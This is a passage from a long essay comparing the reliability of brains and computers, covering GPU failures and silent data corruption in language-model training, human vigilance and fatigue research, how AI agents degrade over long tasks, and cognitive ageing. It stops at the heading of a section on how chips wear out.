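Redundancy has thus returned at the level of the system. It needs less extra hardware than in von Neumann's designs, where thousands of wires do the work of one, because each replica does useful work of its own and only the stored copies of the model are duplicates. Most failures are obvious, which makes this possible. A GPU that has stopped does not respond, so the others can leave it out without taking a vote. Using many small replicas would reduce the capacity lost with each failure, but every replica has to store the entire model, so Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20.

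### Running a finished model

After training, a copy of the model can run on far fewer chips, often on a single server. At Llama 3's rate, eight GPUs would average almost nine months between interruptions, although answering users' requests puts a different load on chips than training does. A failure interrupts only the requests that one copy is handling, and another copy can take them over.

Cui and colleagues found that each of Delta's GPU servers was available 99.5 per cent of the time, so each was out of service for an average of seven minutes a day, or almost two days a year. Two servers that failed independently would both be down for only about 13 minutes a year. But failures are not always independent, and Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, none of them due to a GPU. One followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and three were caused by network problems.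 Adding servers at the same site doesn't protect against such outages, just as averaging over more neurons doesn't remove noise they share.

Jobs that need many servers at once are harder to keep running. Cui and colleagues projected from Delta's record that a large job would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than it uses, to replace the ones that fail. Raising availability to 99.9 per cent would cut this reserve to a quarter of its size.

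A faithful upload might fail more like a training run than a chatbot. Its synaptic strengths alone could fill the memory of about 1,250 GPUs, and if every region of the emulated brain depends on the others, all of those GPUs have to work together. Such an upload would stop about every 40 hours at Llama 3's failure rate, and every six or seven hours at the rate of Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs, whereas a healthy human brain keeps working when a few of its cells die. With frequent checkpoints, the upload might lose only a few minutes of experience each time it stopped.

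### Wrong results without a warning

Silent data corruption is harder to detect than a crash because faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal, and the program keeps using it. The usual cause is a defect that factory testing missed or that developed with wear, and that shows up only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. Error-correcting codes do not solve the problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that these codes protect stored data, so a chip that multiplies two numbers incorrectly stores the wrong product with valid check bits.

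Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. These figures include only cases that were noticed or expected. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers spent several hours to several days on each investigation. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. To find faulty machines, Meta's engineers run the same short piece of training repeatedly with all randomness removed. Healthy servers give identical results, so any difference indicates a fault.

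The best evidence of the effects comes from machines that were actually faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had set aside after they failed its tests. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The errors came in bursts, and one server made none for the first 450 steps. Even in the worst case, the errors changed a step's gradients by only about 5 per cent. The training loss, the measure of the model's error that engineers watch, always looked the same as on the healthy server, but the model's weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones.

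This kind of drift can be harmless, because many different sets of weights work equally well. When Ma and colleagues further trained an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. The answers differed no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the training data in another order. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of everyday reasoning questions, and the resulting model got none of the test questions right, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy one. Similar jumps on other servers came early enough for training to recover.

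Fifteen servers are too few to show how common each outcome is. To measure this, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models on 16 GPUs. They first simulated defects in a GPU's circuits to see what errors would result, then reproduced those errors on one GPU during training. Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and the number format, produced a model that predicted text as well as one trained without faults. Defects that occurred in 1 per cent of training steps or fewer did not measurably worsen text prediction.

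The other runs failed in ways that depended on the precision of the numbers. For the smaller model, 17 per cent of runs in a 16-bit format crashed and 11 per cent finished with a noticeably different, usually worse, model. In an 8-bit format, 42 per cent crashed and only 0.5 per cent finished with a changed model. Failures were therefore more frequent at low precision but much easier to notice. An engineer can restart a crashed run from a checkpoint, but may never find out that a model is slightly damaged. Some models that predicted text normally still did worse on comprehension tests, so the share of harmless faults may be smaller than the headline figure.

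The simplest automatic check flags results that are not valid numbers, such as infinity. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these made up only 1 per cent of some 600 million corrupted values from simulated GPU faults. Half of the corrupted values were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. The check catches a somewhat larger share of faults than of corrupted values, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single infinity among them exposes it.

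A more thorough method is to do the work twice and compare the results. Tung and colleagues note that detecting errors this way doubles the computation, and that correcting them by majority takes three copies, as in von Neumann's first design. Developers therefore have reason to look for methods that need less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for suspicious changes to the weights and repeated the latest step when they found one, which largely prevented the damage in their experiments. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the errors with the largest immediate effect tended to fade, while some that were barely noticeable at first did lasting harm. They repeated only the calculations where such hidden errors arise and monitored the rest, which added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. Both groups used small models and artificial faults, so we don't yet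 know how well these methods would protect a large cluster with real defects.

### A few bits matter a great deal

Errors can also occur in a trained network's stored weights. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 500 trials on a small language model with 8-bit weights. In each trial, three in every ten thousand of the model's weight bits, or about 200,000 bits, were flipped at random. Most of the damaged models still predicted text almost normally, but 26 of the 500 collapsed. Since the number of flipped bits was about the same every time, the outcome depended on which bits had flipped. In the collapsed cases that Liu and Chen examined closely, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the failure.

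If single bits caused all 26 collapses, roughly one bit in four million could cause a collapse. Such a bit is very unlikely to be among the handful that flip by accident in a working computer, and error-correcting memory would normally repair it. Still, a network's tolerance of rounding and pruning is only limited evidence that it can tolerate random bit flips. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero, but a random flip can change any weight, possibly by an enormous amount. A network's many weights protect it well against rounding and pruning, but only on average against random flips.

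### How brains fail

Brains also tolerate a lot of scattered damage. When many neurons share a task, each death removes only a small part of the signal. In Parkinson's disease, the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die gradually, and a patient has often lost around half of the cells in the affected region by the time slowness and tremor lead to a diagnosis. Before then, the surviving cells compensate by releasing more dopamine, and the cells they supply become more sensitive to it.

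The effects of focal injury, which destroys everything in one place, are much less predictable. A stroke little more than a centimetre across can paralyse one side of the body if it is in the internal capsule, a narrow passage deep in the brain where the fibres that control movement run close together. Having many fibres does not help there, because those that might have taken over from one another die together. A stroke of the same size elsewhere may go unnoticed, and brain scans of older people often show old strokes that nobody had suspected.

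In both brains and artificial networks, the location of damage can matter more than the amount. They differ in what a broken part usually does. A dead neuron sends nothing, so it is more like a pruned weight than a flipped bit. An epileptic seizure is more like a flipped bit, because a small patch of overactive cortex can disrupt healthy regions.

The larger difference is in recovery. After a stroke, surviving parts of the brain may take over some of the lost functions during weeks or months of practice, but recovery is often incomplete. A network with frozen weights does not reorganise itself, but an engineer can load an intact copy in minutes and restore everything it could do. This works only if somebody notices the damage and still has a copy from before it began, and silent corruption can prevent both.

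## Why do brains tire within hours, and do machines?

Bostrom begins his second claim by saying that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. In this comparison, fatigue means a decline in performance that continued work causes and rest reverses, not the feeling of being tired. Behrens, Gube and colleagues (2022), in *Fatigue and Human Performance*, count both a drop in performance and a stronger feeling of fatigue as forms of fatigue, since either can occur without the other.

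### Watching a clock for two hours

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the sweep of the radar. A hand moved around a blank white face in regular steps, and observers had to report its occasional double steps. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported the results of two-hour watches with twelve double steps in each half-hour. Observers missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. The average observer therefore missed about one more signal in these later half-hours than in the first, and nearly all of the decline had occurred by the second.

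Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments found the same steep fall followed by a plateau. It can begin much sooner than Bostrom's "few hours". *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a test in which pictures appear one after another for 0.8 seconds each, except for one in ten that stays on for 1.12 seconds. People asked to report the longer ones begin to miss more of them within three minutes.

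Performance also recovers easily. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results could reduce or abolish the decline in Mackworth's observers, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes prevented most of the decline. A telephone call gives tired tissue little time to recover, so its effect suggests that at least part of the decline involves how people direct their attention.

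Long tasks do not always lower performance. In *Test Length and Cognitive Fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) gave 239 first-year students versions of a university entrance test that lasted 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. The students felt more tired the longer they worked, but their average scores were higher on the longer tests. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) found a small decline among Danish schoolchildren. Scores fell by 0.9 per cent of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7 per cent of a standard deviation. Unlike an exam, watching a clock hand offers no variety or reward, so Mackworth's results apply to monotonous watching and are not a general measure of how quickly brains tire.

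### Less sensitive or more cautious?

A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or may have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two with the help of false alarms, which are reports of signals that never occurred. If H is the proportion of signals that the observer reports and F the proportion of non-signals, then

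d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart signals and non-signals are in the observer's perception, and the criterion c measures how much evidence the observer demands before reporting one.

Suppose an observer reports 84 per cent of signals and 1 per cent of non-signals, and an hour later reports only 74 per cent of signals. If the observer has merely become more cautious, false alarms should have fallen to about 0.4 per cent. If sensitivity has dropped and the criterion has stayed the same, they should have risen to about 2.4 per cent. With a hundred non-signals in each half-hour, that means zero or one false alarm in the first case and two or three in the second, a difference too small to detect in one person's results. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that in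 many classic tests false alarms are so rare from the start that the two explanations cannot be told apart.

This is one reason the dispute has lasted sixty years. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers grew more cautious, although detections did not fall in that study. In the same year Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity, even when observers had to choose between alternatives, so caution could make no difference. A 1970 review listed more than ten studies in which sensitivity held steady, and several by Mackworth and her colleague in which it did not. Klein and Feltmate add that an observer may stop attending, by looking away or daydreaming. This lowers both hits and false alarms, which looks in the statistics like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity.

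Newer experiments vary how easy the signals are to see, which helps to distinguish between poorer perception, greater caution and more lapses of attention. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first such study found all three changes, but later ones confirmed only the last two. On balance, the evidence favours a change in how people use their perception over a deterioration of perception itself.

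### Does hard thinking use something up?

One family of explanations is metabolic. Work might exhaust some resource in the brain or leave behind a substance that takes time to clear. The best-known recent evidence comes from *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler and colleagues, 2022). In an experiment that took 6.25 hours of one day, about forty volunteers did either a hard or an easy version of the same letter tasks, which tested memory and switching between rules. In between, they made choices about money. Those with the hard version increasingly preferred rewards that came soon and took little effort. The researchers also measured the concentration of chemicals in the brain with a type of scan called magnetic resonance spectroscopy. In the last 75 minutes, glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, measured relative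 to a reference chemical, was 10 to 11 per cent higher in the hard-task group than in the easy-task group. There was no such difference in the visual cortex. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that glutamate builds up outside the cells during hard thinking, and that the need to clear it makes further effort harder.

The proposal conflicts with simple arithmetic in Möller's *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (2022). Brain tissue contains around 10 millimoles of glutamate per litre, nearly all of it inside cells, so a 10 per cent rise is about 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The fluid outside the cells takes up only a fifth of the cortex. If all the extra glutamate were in that fluid, its concentration there would have risen by about 5 millimoles per litre, a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. Even if every synapse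 released glutamate at the same moment, the scan's reading would rise by only about 0.15 per cent, far too little to detect.

Möller also objects that the study had no scan from before the work began, so it could not show directly that glutamate rose in anyone. The difference between the groups came from a fall in the easy-task group, whose brains may have become more efficient as the task became routine. The scan also has trouble distinguishing glutamate from glutamine, a related but harmless chemical. These objections count strongly against toxic build-up outside the cells, but Möller accepts that hard work might exhaust some other metabolic resource. Glutamate is also unlikely to be a simple measure of fatigue. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* compared different people and found that those with intermediate glutamate levels in a nearby frontal region were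 the most willing to make a mental effort.

Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest that the limited resource is glycogen, a store of sugar in astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. In their model, the brain reduces activity in advance to avoid running low. Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, focuses instead on the fluid between cells, where neural activity changes the concentrations of potassium and other ions. Sustained work might make it harder to keep these concentrations suitable for the task and to readjust them afterwards. Consistent with this, brain activity takes several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. Monai found no direct test of the idea during ordinary mental work.

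### Or does the brain lose interest?

Other explanations treat fatigue as a decision. A person can concentrate on only one or two things at a time, so continuing one task means giving up others. On the opportunity-cost account, the feeling of effort increases with the value of the best alternative and as the present task yields less. Behrens and colleagues describe one such view, that fatigue redirects people towards more rewarding or easier activities, and a rival view, that it protects them from future harm.

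The accounts predict different remedies. If a brain region has run short of something, only resting that region should help. If the task no longer seems worth the effort, a better reward or some novelty should help at once. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment supports the second prediction, but his appeals to participants to pay attention failed, which shows that people cannot simply decide to stop being tired. Both accounts could be true, because the brain could use a forecast of its own reserves to judge whether a task is worth continuing, as Christie and Schrater propose.

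Experiments on "ego depletion" once seemed to show that self-control draws on a limited supply, because people who had just exercised it on one task did worse on the next. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Another project with 36 laboratories, which Vohs and colleagues published in 2021, found an effect of 0.06. These results remove what had been the main experimental support for a willpower supply that runs out quickly, but the experiments involved only minutes of effort, so they don't rule out fatigue after a day's work.

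Sleep pressure, by contrast, builds up with time awake, whatever a person does with that time, and only sleep relieves it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled experiments in which people stayed awake for up to two days. Their lapses in simple tests of attention, such as pressing a button when a light appears, worsened by 0.78 standard deviations. Their accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Sleepy people thus fail mainly by missing things, as Mackworth's observers did.

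Bostrom is right that human performance often declines within hours, but the decline is uneven and nobody has established its cause. The cause matters a great deal for uploads. The next question is what could produce a similar decline in a machine.

### Heat, leaks and a clock that drifted

Chips slow down when they get too hot. A processor that reaches its temperature limit lowers its clock speed until it has cooled, which fits the definition of fatigue quite literally. But the heat does not keep building up. A chip that uses P watts settles at a temperature of

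T = T₀ + PR,

where T₀ is the temperature of the air or water that cools it and R is the number of degrees it warms for each watt. With an R of 0.07, a 700-watt processor runs 49 degrees above its coolant, after an hour and after a month alike. If that is below the limit, the chip never has to slow down. It needs no sleep either, and engineers can keep it busy day and night, apart from the breakdowns and maintenance that interrupt any large cluster.

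Programs can deteriorate even when their chips do not. Some fail to release memory they no longer need, and slow down until someone restarts them. A more serious case occurred in 1991, when an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) traced the failure to software. The system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a slightly rounded number. After about 100 hours of continuous running, its clock was wrong by a third of a second, enough to make it look for the missile more than half a kilometre from the right place. The battery's performance declined with continued work even though its chips worked as designed, and a restart would have restored it by resetting the error to zero.

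A language model with frozen weights has fewer ways to decline like this, since the millionth user of the day gets the same model as the first. Within a single task, however, the context grows with every step. If a model gets worse as it works, the cause must be that growing context or the program around the model.

### A small risk at every step

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but this doesn't prove that they tire. If a task has n steps that each succeed with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. This is called compounding error, and it occurs even if the agent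 is as good at the last step as at the first.

| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps that an agent completes with probability s is

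ln s / ln p.

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the achievable task about ten times longer, so a small improvement on a single step can matter a great deal over a long task. Checking also lowers the error rate: if an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, then notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9 per cent. A digital circuit does something similar when each gate restores the signal before passing it on.

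Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks and records which ones an agent completes. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, every agent has a half-life equal to its 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with an even chance of finishing a one-hour task has one chance in four of finishing a two-hour task. The length of task that it completes 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, METR estimated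 an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant risk of failure, they would have completed less than half a per cent of twelve-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, which is the figure for six hours), but they completed over 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might combine results from people of very different ability.

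### Do agents get worse as they go?

If an AI agent tired, its risk of failure would rise during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show that this risk falls, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Several analysts, including Ord, had concluded from METR's curves in 2026 that it does fall.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. As tasks get longer, its overall success rate drops by 28 per cent over the first hour but by only 7 per cent between the ninth and the tenth, because by then nearly all the successes are on the easier kind of task. The risk of failure seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

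Repeating the same task gives more information. With a constant risk, an agent should be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in two attempts as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. If it does better on the repeated short task, the second hour of a long task must be harder than the first. Zhao's formula for this comparison is

m(t) = S(2^(1/k) t),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, m(t) is the chance of completing it in both of two attempts, and k is greater than 1 if the risk rises. On METR's data, none of the models showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five most advanced models in an older release of the data, the results pointed to a rising one, but in a newer release the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

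Even the older result can be interpreted in two ways. Zhao's method assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer, but nobody observed the same task at two lengths. If human working time is only a loose measure of difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed at a given task every time or never, which would also make repeated success more common than expected under a constant risk of failure. Experiments that follow an agent step by step avoid this problem.

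Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth step, even the best model tested without written reasoning, which had 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, which compounding error alone does not explain.

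To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models still did somewhat worse at step 100 than at step 1, so the length of the context did some harm. The largest models stayed near-perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at step 100 fell further, even in the largest models, and more errors caused a larger drop. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

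Models trained by trial and error to write out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem. At step 100, they were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. They could also add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 added more than 2,100 at 80 per cent accuracy, while large models without written reasoning managed no more than six. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be largely a weakness of earlier models. Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and saw something like it in 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the runs, but they had to use their judgement in deciding which failures to count.

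### Does a shorter memory help?

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting old text from the context should help, and Sinha and colleagues found that it did. A 12-billion-weight model kept its running total correct for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more.

Mittal (September 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine models and more than 10,000 runs of up to 32 steps. In three of the four tasks, the model followed a stream of instructions to update several account balances, track a variable among distractions, or edit a short string of letters. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about a third when the model could see the full history, and by half when it could see only a recent window and a summary of the current state. When all the instructions came in one message,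 the odds fell at about the same rate as with the full history.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the last total contains everything the model needs, so cutting the history removes only old errors. A model that tracks several balances may need one that last changed twenty steps ago, and if the summary has it wrong, the model can no longer check the history and correct it. This explanation fits the string-editing task less well, because the latest string should be enough there too. Mittal suggests that models also lose the support of their own earlier reasoning. The two studies used different models, which may also have contributed to the different results. A sensible rule would be to delete only what is wrong or useless, but an agent has to be able to recognise it.

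Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third. Some of this decline may be another form of compounding error, because an early mistake in a balance can make every later balance wrong, even if the model does each later sum correctly. Mittal notes that models rarely recovered from a first error. In the fourth task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, inspecting one at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Every success rate in this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about fifteen attempts, so small differences mean little.

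The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by 2026 standards. The paper's forecasts for realistic work deserve little weight, because the paper projects 42 per cent success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2 per cent. The experiments are better evidence that some agents get worse over long tasks than of how quickly current agents do.

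### How long can current agents work?

The strongest agents can now complete tasks that take a person more than a working day. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour.

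The horizon describes the size of a task, which an agent may finish much faster than a person would. Agents fail half their attempts at tasks of this length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three or four hours. An agent can run for weeks, but after a certain point something has probably gone wrong.

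Agents therefore have a limit that resembles fatigue, but rest does not remove it, because an agent left idle overnight has the same context in the morning. Starting a fresh context removes any decline that the old one caused, but the agent loses whatever it had learned about the task and not written down. Errors compound either way, because an agent that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps will still do so with a fresh context.

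### Rested copies and edited brains

A faithful upload would tire for whatever reasons people do. Sotala mentions two remedies, copying and editing, which come from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the social consequences of emulation. Copying means saving the upload while it is rested and motivated, running it until it begins to tire, then deleting it and restarting from the saved copy. Editing means changing the emulated brain so that the upload no longer gets bored or tired.

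Restarting works whatever the cause of fatigue, because it returns the entire brain to its rested state. This also erases everything the brain has learned since then. The restarted upload doesn't remember the work, the people it spoke to or the idea it had just before the end, so it has to rely on notes. If a shift lasts four hours and reading the notes takes half an hour, the upload spends an eighth of its time catching up, and the notes grow longer as the project does. After a thousand shifts it would be no more skilled than on its first. An AI agent that starts each session with a fresh context is in much the same position.

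The method therefore suits short, separate tasks, such as answering questions or checking documents, much better than it suits research, where understanding builds up over months. For work like that, it might be better to let the upload sleep, even if sleep takes up a third of its running time.

Restarting also requires an upload that accepts being deleted at the end of each shift. Some might regard this as losing an afternoon's memories, and others as death. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If so, the uploads that minded deletion least might do most of the work, though this is speculative because no uploads exist.

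Editing out fatigue would preserve the upload's memories, but it requires knowing what causes fatigue. The easiest case would be a substance that builds up or an energy store that runs down, because a programmer could hold that one quantity at its rested level without changing the synapses. The upload's stamina would then come from being software. If fatigue is instead the brain's estimate that its time would be better spent elsewhere, removing it could leave an upload that works tirelessly on something pointless. And if sleep does maintenance that learning requires, as many neuroscientists think, an upload that no longer felt sleepy would still need that maintenance.

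In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex before volunteers chose whether to do demanding memory tasks. According to their model of the choices, the disruption reduced the fatigue that built up with repeated effort. It also made the volunteers less willing to exert effort. The same patch of cortex seems to affect both fatigue and willingness to exert effort, so an edit to one could easily disturb the other.

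Sotala proposes handling such risks by trying each change on many copies, testing them for a long time and keeping only the versions that work. He concedes that some harm might take longer to appear than the tests last. To show that an upload could work for a year without rest, a programmer would have to run a copy through a year of experience without rest, and that copy would be the first to suffer any harm this caused.

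## Why do brains decline over decades, and how long could a digital mind last?

Bostrom's second claim also compares lifespans. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he writes that brains "start to permanently decay after a few decades of subjective time" and that microprocessors do not. Unlike fatigue, this decline does not go away with rest, and it affects some mental abilities much earlier than others.

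### Which abilities decline, and when?

Psychologists often distinguish fluid abilities, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ones, which are acquired knowledge and skills. *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* explains that fluid abilities tend to fall throughout adult life, while crystallised ones tend to improve for most of it and hold steady in healthy old age. The paper adds that this division may be too simple, because speed and memory are very sensitive to age but seem distinct from fluid ability.

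*When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) compared people of different ages, including more than 48,000 who took tests online. People matched digits to symbols fastest around the end of secondary school. Some kinds of short-term memory held steady through early adulthood and declined from the thirties. Vocabulary peaked in middle age or later. These abilities also decline at different rates in old age. *Predictors of longitudinal cognitive ageing from age 70 to 82* followed Scots born in 1936 and found that processing speed fell the most, and that memory fell less than the ability to reason about shapes and space.

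The age at which decline appears to begin depends on how researchers measure it. A cross-sectional study tests people of different ages at the same time, so its results also include differences between generations. Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, a group of 70-year-olds would score about 12 points below a group of 30-year-olds even if nobody had declined. The rise was larger in reasoning than in vocabulary, so generational differences can produce the same pattern as ageing, in which reasoning declines and vocabulary holds steady.

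A longitudinal study avoids this problem by testing the same people repeatedly. According to *Individual Differences in Developmental Change*, such studies suggest that most abilities last until the sixties or later, though people differ considerably in how fast they change. *Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank* used both methods on volunteers initially aged 38 to 73. In people tested twice, visual memory and processing speed declined much less than the gap between age groups had implied. Reasoning scores rose across age groups until 60, perhaps because the test included verbal puzzles that reward knowledge.

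Cross-sectional studies tend to date the decline too early, but longitudinal studies tend to date it too late, because people do better on a test they have taken before, even several years earlier, and those who are declining are more likely to drop out. In *Timing of Onset of Cognitive Decline* (2012), Singh-Manoux and colleagues tested more than 7,000 British civil servants three times in ten years. Reasoning scores fell by 3.6 per cent in men aged 45 to 49 at the start and by 9.6 per cent in men aged 65 to 70, while vocabulary did not decline. Bostrom's "few decades" is about right for speed and reasoning about new problems, but several decades too early for knowledge.

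### What changes in an ageing brain

Brains shrink with age. Hedman and colleagues' *Human Brain Changes across the Life Span* (2012) reviewed 56 studies that had scanned the same people more than once. Brain volume fell by about 0.2 per cent a year after 35, and the rate rose gradually to 0.5 per cent at 60 and somewhat more after that. At these rates, an 80-year-old has lost about a sixth of the brain volume they had at 35.

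Dead neurons explain less of the missing sixth than early counts suggested. Those counts, beginning in the 1950s, seemed to show losses of around half in some areas of cortex. But researchers had counted the cells in a given volume of preserved tissue, and preservation shrinks young brains more than old ones, which packs the young brains' neurons closer together. Some of the older brains had probably also come from people with undiagnosed dementia.

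Later researchers estimated the total number of neurons instead. *Neocortical Neuron Number in Humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) examined 94 brains from people aged 20 to 90 and found only about 10 per cent fewer neurons in the cortex at the end of that range. The difference is about two billion cells, or nearly one a second over 70 years. But if the neurons' errors are independent and the brain averages their signals, losing a tenth of the neurons increases the error of the average by only about 5 per cent.

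Connections decline more than cell numbers do. In the prefrontal cortex of old rhesus monkeys, researchers found about a third fewer dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses form. The animals had mainly lost thin spines, which grow and disappear more readily than thick ones and may therefore matter more for new learning. White matter also deteriorates. It consists largely of axons wrapped in a fatty insulating layer called myelin. *Marked Loss of Myelinated Nerve Fibers in the Human Brain with Age* (Marner et al., 2003) estimated the total length of these fibres at 176,000 kilometres in a 20-year-old man and 97,000 in an 80-year-old. Myelin makes signals travel faster, so its loss could help explain why processing speed declines early and substantially, but this is hard to prove in people because many other things change at the same time.

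Dementia, by contrast, involves the death of many neurons. Gómez-Isla and colleagues (1996) counted cells in the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. They found no loss in healthy people between 60 and 90, but people with very mild Alzheimer's disease had about 60 per cent fewer neurons in one layer than healthy people did. *World Alzheimer Report 2015* estimated that the number of people who develop dementia each year rises from 3.9 in a thousand at ages 60 to 64 to 105 in a thousand at 90 or over, doubling with every 6.3 years of age. That puts the risk for a 75-year-old at about 1.5 per cent a year.

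The brain replaces some of its parts. Most proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks before the cell makes new ones. Neurons are much harder to replace because their connections hold what the person has learned, so a replacement would first have to acquire the same connections.

### How chips wear out

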